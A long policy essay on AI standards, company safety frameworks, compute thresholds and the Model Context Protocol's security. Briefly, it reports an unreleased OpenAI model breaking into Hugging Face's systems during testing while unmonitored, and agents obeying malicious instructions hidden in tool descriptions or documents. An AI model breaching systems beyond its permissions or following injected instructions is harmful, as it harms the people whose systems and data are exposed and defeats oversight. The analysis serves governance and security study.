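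The lack of measurement methods is a wider gap. White (2026), in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, quotes Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, as saying that standards describe what good looks like but "they don't tell you how to measure good". European laboratories had the same measurement problem with nanomaterials.

### The NIST framework

In the United States the nearest equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It groups an organisation's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is free and voluntary, and NIST does not certify compliance with it. White reports that American organisations rely on it because there is no general federal AI law. Some states have given it legal weight. A 2025 Texas law, for example, helps a company defend itself if it has substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI or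 another recognised framework.

### Europe's missing standards

The European Union gave formal standards a much larger role. Since 1985, many of its product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The AI Act of 2024 follows this model for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

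The European Commission set out the four-step procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, their committee drafts it, the Commission checks the result against the law, and, if satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may show compliance in some other way, but it must then make the case itself.

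CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards before Parliament passed the AI Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | Commission amends the request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
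| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk AI |
| October 2026 | Commission cites the first standard |

The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system, although using an existing international standard might have saved time. It found a basic difference in how the two define "risk": ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. In webinar slides, BSI (2026) lists other gaps, including that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 covers a strategy for complying with the Act. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286, arranged around the relevant article of the law.

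In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the other drafts and found problems with those too, in the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and the way the standards fitted together.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the unusual measures of October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Still, CEN and CENELEC treat the first edition as something to correct soon, much as Cerf treated the 32-bit address. Their commitment is firmer than Cerf's because JTC 21 is to start on the next version immediately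 after publication.

Companies meanwhile complained that they could not comply with the Act without the promised standards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists late standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

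Unlike the ARPANET's managers in 1983, the EU had made its timetable depend on a private committee. The Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself to replace missing standards, but in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to.

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, a little over three years after the Commission's request. The draft had gone out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, and national bodies approved it in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, lists it as the only harmonised standard under the Act, with the rest still in development. About ten weeks before the end-of-year target, companies were still waiting for standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among others.

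None of this work specifically covers frontier models. By that October the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It instead pointed their developers to a code of practice, which cannot give them the presumption of conformity.

### Who attends

The evidence on who writes these standards is poor. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also prohibits participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics.

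Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's experts came from companies or consultancies. But when a task group within the committee sent members a questionnaire that March, the results put civil society, public authorities, academics and independents at more than half. The results may differ because of who answered the questionnaire, or because a self-employed consultant can count as either independent or corporate. The Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients, which would help to resolve the difference.

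Seats are also a rough guide to influence. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives each such organisation about €0.4 million to €1.7 million a year for all its standards work, but they still report that the length and cost of the process make it hard to contribute. A large company can more easily keep an engineer on a committee for several years. The Commission answers that the work requires industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users.

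Researchers could measure influence on internet standards directly because the IETF publishes its drafts with the writers' names. Outsiders cannot do the same for JTC 21, whose working papers are not public. The Commission argues that these papers are not part of EU law and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed a 14-month inquiry into the Observatory's complaint, finding no maladministration by the Commission but saying that the Commission should encourage the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

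### Chinese standards

China has taken part in SC 42 from the start, but its most specific rules on AI safety come from TC260, a domestic committee that writes cybersecurity standards. In early 2024 TC260 published basic security requirements for generative AI services. They list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers.

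Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, China's TC260-003, a technical document on the security of generative AI services, sets pass marks for what a model produces. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 for a test, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in a set it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent in a set it should answer. These requirements gained force through registration, because providers of services to the public that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment, for which the document gives the method, and file with the internet regulator. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

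Numerical tests are easier to enforce than management procedures, but these mainly concern what a chatbot tells the public. The 2024 document mentions the risks that worry frontier researchers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help to make malware or biological weapons. It says providers should pay attention to these risks but sets no test for them. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, gives longer guidance on misuse and loss of control.

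### What came of Cihon's advice

When Cihon wrote, the leading laboratories that shared these concerns were "conspicuously absent" from formal standards work. OpenAI's charter left standards for later, and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, preferred to develop informal best practices. Cihon warned that standards work would go ahead without them and might serve only market efficiency and general ethics. Cihon's report made four recommendations, with uneven results.

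Cihon wanted laboratories to build the capacity to take part in standards work. They have done so slowly and mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In June 2026, seven years after Cihon's report, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announced a formal project on frontier AI and invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the project's title as "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The project belongs to INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, and covers assessing and managing the dangers that the most advanced general-purpose systems may pose to public safety, such as new cyber or biological threats.

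Rohit Israni, who runs the company CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, endorsed the project in the announcement and was to lead a session on it that July with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The project was then recruiting contributors. If it takes three years, as is usual at ISO, the standard will appear in mid-2029. The INCITS committee also represents the United States in SC 42, so it could later offer the text as the basis for an international standard. The standard's title suggests that it will be another one for managing risk. Drafting had barely begun, so it was unclear whether it would include tests or limits for models.

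The report also urged AI researchers to join committees, or to develop a standard independently and then hand it to an international body. The independent route has attracted more support. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, proposes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work out good practice with developers first, so that it can inform formal standards later. Some researchers go further and argue that formal bodies should not set standards for frontier AI yet.

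Cihon's request for more research on standards has been the easiest to meet. The two studies that drew lessons for AI from other industries, the CSET workshops and the Montreal report, came afterwards. In its 2024 plan, NIST also sorted topics by whether the science was ready for standards. It listed shared testing practices and incident response plans as ready, and methods for interpreting what happens inside a model as needing more basic research.

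The last recommendation, to use standards to spread a culture of safety among developers, has made the least progress. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence of procedures, but those procedures need not apply to the researchers who train the most capable models. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks were emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Cihon had expected market demand to do least in this area. Formal bodies had produced no standard for it, and developers had written most of the existing rules for themselves.

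## Company safety frameworks and compute thresholds, 2023–2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

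### From one company to twenty

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For each level, it listed the safeguards that a model of that ability would need. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea.

Anthropic hoped that others would copy the policy, and Anthropic (2026) still describes good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has an interest in this account, and companies also faced other pressures. The British government asked leading developers to publish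 their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

All three documents have the same four parts. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests whether the model can do it. A model that reaches the threshold requires extra safeguards, and the company then decides whether to continue training or release it. Each company chose which risks to cover and set its own thresholds and safeguards.

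In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy any model whose severe risks it could not keep below the thresholds it had set. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the light wording came from negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Nobody enforces the commitments. CSIS cites a tracker of compliance that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

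### Into law

The EU's AI Act requires in broad terms that developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems against attack. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published the code in July 2025.

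The code's safety chapter kept the companies' four-part structure and added coverage of large-scale manipulation of the public, deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, and a requirement for outside evaluators. Companies objected that outside evaluation went beyond the Act. The final text exempts a developer if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

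California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have put duties on auditors and on operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned a report from academics. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. While legislators were working on the bill, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law, and later endorsed SB 53.

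California legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also lost its audit requirement, along with its whistleblower protections. Its final version copies California's definition of the companies it covers but gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, uses the 15-day limit and requires independent audits starting in 2028.

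CSIS compared nine texts, including the Seoul commitments, the EU code, Anthropic's proposal and six state bills. All require or recommend writing a safety framework, publishing it in some form, assessing risks and taking measures to reduce them. CSIS calls this an emerging consensus. The texts differ on which models and harms to cover. American laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the law, or over $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

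Many of the same people worked on the nine texts, so the texts are not independent judgements. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired an EU working group on reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was vice-chair of another EU group and co-wrote Newsom's report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on nearly all of the texts. CSIS concludes that the European and American rules developed together, rather than Europe simply exporting its own. It also regards the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. Legislators mostly dropped or softened the provisions that companies opposed most strongly.

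### One threshold in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic worries that AI that improves AI could make every other danger arrive very quickly.

1. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.
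2. To test for a doubling, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without AI's help, and with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computation each year and also use it three times as efficiently, which makes a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one year would be 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain.
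3. The safeguards include logging all critical development work and using AI to check the logs, ambitious research on security, tests of whether the models behave as intended, and a published Risk Report that an outside expert has reviewed.
4. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether to proceed. If their case rests largely on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve.

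Anthropic has redefined this threshold at least twice in 2026.

| Version of the policy | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to |

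No test can show whether a model meets the latest definition, because the definition depends on a trend and on what would have happened otherwise. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

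On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety report concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, five days after METR published both reviews, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this decision on the models Anthropic expected to build rather than those it already had. The two statements are compatible, but they show that whether a company meets the threshold can depend on whether it assesses a single model or a trend.

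### Weakened promises

Anthropic's first RSP implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. A footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

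In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause. It also turned the strongest security measures, which would protect models from theft by hostile governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Cihon saw the same difficulty in enforced standards. Anthropic also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards.

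In return, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and it kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better to be honest about that. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and others made in Seoul not to develop models whose risks they could not contain.

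OpenAI had weakened its framework earlier, in April 2025. It stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability, where its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also began to study whether models could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune (2025) reported. The new framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones.

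In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind had also said that its safeguards might depend on what other companies did. That September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. The two companies moved in opposite directions on nearly the same risk, but both frameworks kept the same format.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model in development, as its framework required, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a second reason for the rewrite, which is that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems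 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now runs monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of its most capable training runs.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, at which a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August under stricter security, and it later released the model.

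Anthropic, meanwhile, had not promised to pause, but on 30 November it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help to build its successor. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Here too the company adopted a practice voluntarily and then proposed it as legislation, this time in a stricter form.

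### What the law has fixed

Large AI developers can no longer easily stop publishing safety frameworks. A developer that stopped would break the law in California and, from January 2027, in New York and Illinois. In the EU, it would have to show in another way that it complied with the AI Act.

The promises are still easy to change. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after the start of April 2026. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. When a company makes an important change, SB 53 requires only that it publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days.

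The law has also led Anthropic to split its commitments between a compliance framework for SB 53 and its RSP, which remains a voluntary policy. California can fine companies that break the frameworks they publish under the law, so they have a reason to include only promises they are sure they can keep and to put more ambitious goals elsewhere.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with formal risk management standards, including ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. The frameworks were better on dangers specific to frontier AI, with concrete thresholds, points at which testing must happen and, in some cases, outside tests. But they often did not define risk, explain why thresholds were set where they were, or connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm.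 The ISO standards cover all of this, but in abstract terms, and were not written for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. A formal standard built this way could require companies to justify their thresholds, which no current American law does in any detail.

California's law deliberately leaves most of these choices to companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes the same trade-off as Collingridge, between entrenching ineffective rules and exposing people to serious harm by waiting. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, since companies disclose what they do and officials check it. It also warns that California's first decisions, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Some of the study's contributors have since joined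 Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, so the group of people writing and applying these rules remains small.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrections. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office still has little power over the definitions it enforces, because companies set them. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, for example, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could choose differently and still comply. Martino Lena thinks the technology moves too fast for regulators to set fixed safety standards, and proposes that the office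 instead publish a list of the points where developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would then explain what it decided at each point.

### Counting operations

Most of these laws use a compute threshold to define which models they cover. The threshold is a total number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, used to train a model. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need over 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶, but 10,000 such chips could do it in about 116 days.

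"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research groups and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested 10²⁶ operations of training compute as an example of a possible threshold. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number that October and required developers to tell the government about models above it. No known model had reached it at the time. According to CSIS, EU negotiators used the order as a reference point for their own rules on general-purpose models. In December they settled on 10²⁵, which the Commission said would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

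Training computation was always meant as a rough substitute for capability. More of it had generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Because the measure is rough, the AI Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is in the highest risk class. The developer can argue that it is not, and the Commission can place models below the threshold in the class.

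Better methods have weakened the link between computation and capability. If developers become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, after three years they need one twenty-seventh of the computation for the same result. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have taken about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in October 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train, although the research behind it probably cost far more. New York's legislators included distilled models in a draft of the RAISE Act, then removed them. CSIS thinks they probably realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

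Outsiders also struggle to tell which models exceed the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that the law covers Anthropic too. Epoch can estimate a model's training compute only when the developer reveals enough about the training, and many developers no longer do.

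| Rule | Threshold | Further test | How to change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data | The commerce secretary could redefine it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Commission can add smaller models | A Commission act, unless Parliament or member states object |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | A new state law |

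President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California adopted its compute threshold eight months later and New York followed. Legislators borrowed a number that companies already knew. Network effects do not explain the choice, since nothing stops working if two places use different thresholds.

Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but legislators dropped that provision. The final law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

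## Protocols for AI agents, 2024–2026

AI agents from different companies have to connect to the same outside software, so agent protocols have the network effects that safety frameworks lack. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions such as sending an email or editing a file. An agent protocol is a set of rules for connecting agents to tools, users or other agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024.

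### What happens when an agent uses a tool

A tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each combination of application and tool. At worst, 20 applications and 500 tools would need 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, or 520 in total. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gives the effort of building custom connections as the reason for creating MCP.

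A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server. It can run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) gave the example of an electronics maker whose support assistant can consult troubleshooting guides. With MCP, the assistant might work like this:

1. The assistant application asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with one entry, a tool named "search", along with a description and the inputs it needs.
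2. A customer writes that a speaker won't pair with a phone. The application passes the question and the list of tools to the language model.
3. The model produces a request to use "search" with the words "speaker will not pair".
4. The application sends the server a message that contains the method ("tools/call"), the name of the tool and the search words. It can ask a person to approve this first.
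5. The server searches the guides and returns the text it finds, and the model uses that text to write an answer.

The message in step 4 has the same format whether the tool searches guides, transfers money or moves a robot. Another company's assistant could use the same server unchanged.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An MCP tool performs a specified operation and returns the result, while an agent that receives a task through A2A works out the steps itself. A travel assistant might use MCP to look up a flight and A2A to ask an airline's agent to rearrange a cancelled trip.

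### From Anthropic to a foundation

According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), David Soria Parra proposed MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and they spent the next few months building it. Anthropic released it as open-source software on 25 November 2024.

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025. A developer who wrote one server could now reach users of both companies' models, which gave other developers and AI companies more reason to adopt the protocol. By the end of the year Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot supported it too. MCP had become a de facto standard in about a year, before any formal body adopted a standard for the same job.

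In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said in the announcement that the move would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven as it becomes critical infrastructure for AI" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined in August 2026, so one foundation now hosts both protocols.

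### How widely people use it

In their October 2026 paper, Bucknall and colleagues report more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. They estimate that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry of MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates. After Stein removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, and entries that were not really servers with clearly defined tools, 19,388 remained, offering 177,436 tools. The 19,388 figure is a better count of servers, although it covers only public ones. The comparison with the internet also makes MCP's growth look more remarkable than it is, because a computer on the early internet was an expensive machine, whereas an MCP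 server is a small program that a developer can distribute over the existing internet.

Downloads of MCP's official software kits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Automated systems can download the same kit many times, so these figures are a better measure of growth in use than of how many people use MCP.

Stein also found that tools that modify something, for example by editing files or sending money, rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. A security flaw can therefore do more damage than it could when most tools only retrieved information.

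### Adding security afterwards

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could build up a security deficit, as the internet did, that becomes harder to correct as more people adopt the protocol. They describe practical obstacles to correcting it, such as the cost of new software, interruptions to service and the need to keep working with older versions. They also describe economic obstacles, which arise when a secure version brings each user little benefit until others adopt it. Both kinds of obstacle slowed the spread of HTTPS and IPv6.

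MCP did not at first require any check on who was connecting. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers had in mind a single application talking to a program on the same computer. In March 2025 the specification added optional authorisation for remote servers, using OAuth, a system that lets people give an application limited access to an account without revealing their password.

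Many MCP servers still don't require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools. Most of the unprotected servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

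Registering applications has also caused trouble. Under OAuth, developers normally register an application with a service before it requests access. That is impractical when thousands of servers may receive requests from any number of agent applications. MCP therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself the first time it connects. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) criticises this method because nothing ties a registered application to a real developer or company, so a server has no way to identify who is responsible for it.

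Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used dynamic registration. They found registration flaws in 96.6 percent of them and at least one security flaw of any kind in all of them. Many of the flaws could let an attacker read private information or take over a user's account. The result doesn't apply to all MCP servers, since fewer than half of the servers with OAuth advertised dynamic registration. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may have been better protected than the ones they tested.

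In November 2025 the specification adopted a different preferred method, in which an application publishes a description of itself at a web address it controls, giving the server a way to identify the application's owner. Dynamic registration stayed as a fallback so that existing software would keep working, the same reason web servers kept export-grade ciphers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, announced that dynamic registration was formally deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. A new policy requires at least twelve months' notice before removal but sets no deadline for it.

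In April 2026 a dispute began over who should check the commands that start MCP servers. OX Security reported that when an application starts a server on the user's computer, MCP's official software development kits pass the command in the application's settings to the operating system without checking it. Anyone able to alter those settings could make the computer run harmful code. One proposed remedy was to start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that the behavior was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and that each application's developers are responsible for protecting them. MCP's security policy now states this position.

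Bucknall and colleagues point out that the remedy would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish a verifiable description of each server, and application developers would have had to check it. Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, because any program that starts other programs has to trust some instruction. But a check built into a few official kits would reach far more users than one that each developer has to remember to add.

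Some weaknesses lie in the models rather than the protocol. An agent may obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description or in a document it reads, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. Companies also update their models every few months, so the weaknesses keep changing. The protocol can help identify a tool's owner, but an identified owner may still be dishonest. In one case, an unofficial email server worked normally for 15 versions before its developer made it secretly copy users' messages to an outside address.

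Bucknall and colleagues say that they did not measure a security deficit in MCP. They show that the conditions for one exist and recommend further studies. Zhou and colleagues document many flaws, but they have only one set of measurements, so their study cannot show whether the problem is growing or whether MCP servers are worse than comparable web services.

The proposed remedies follow the example of HTTPS. Free, automated services could scan and certify servers. Official software kits could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, and governments or large companies could require verification for critical servers. These measures depend on security features that, in many cases, nobody has yet written into the protocol.

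MCP's maintainers have shown that they can still make large changes to the protocol. Under the original design, an application opened a session with a server and the server had to remember it, which made it difficult to spread a popular service across many machines. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it, including the version of the protocol. This changed the core of the protocol 20 months after its release, when developers were already downloading its software development kits almost half a billion times a month. The maintainers could put most of the change into the kits, so they did not have to persuade every developer to write new code. However, they cannot make developers install the new kits.

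### Who controls MCP

Two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say over MCP. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) announced the appointment of Delimarsky, an Anthropic engineer, in April. According to the Model Context Protocol's published description of roles, lead maintainers are appointed for life. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the six core maintainers, who vote on changes to the specification. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other chooses a successor. Open-source developers call this arrangement a "benevolent dictator for life", and Python and PyTorch have used versions of it.

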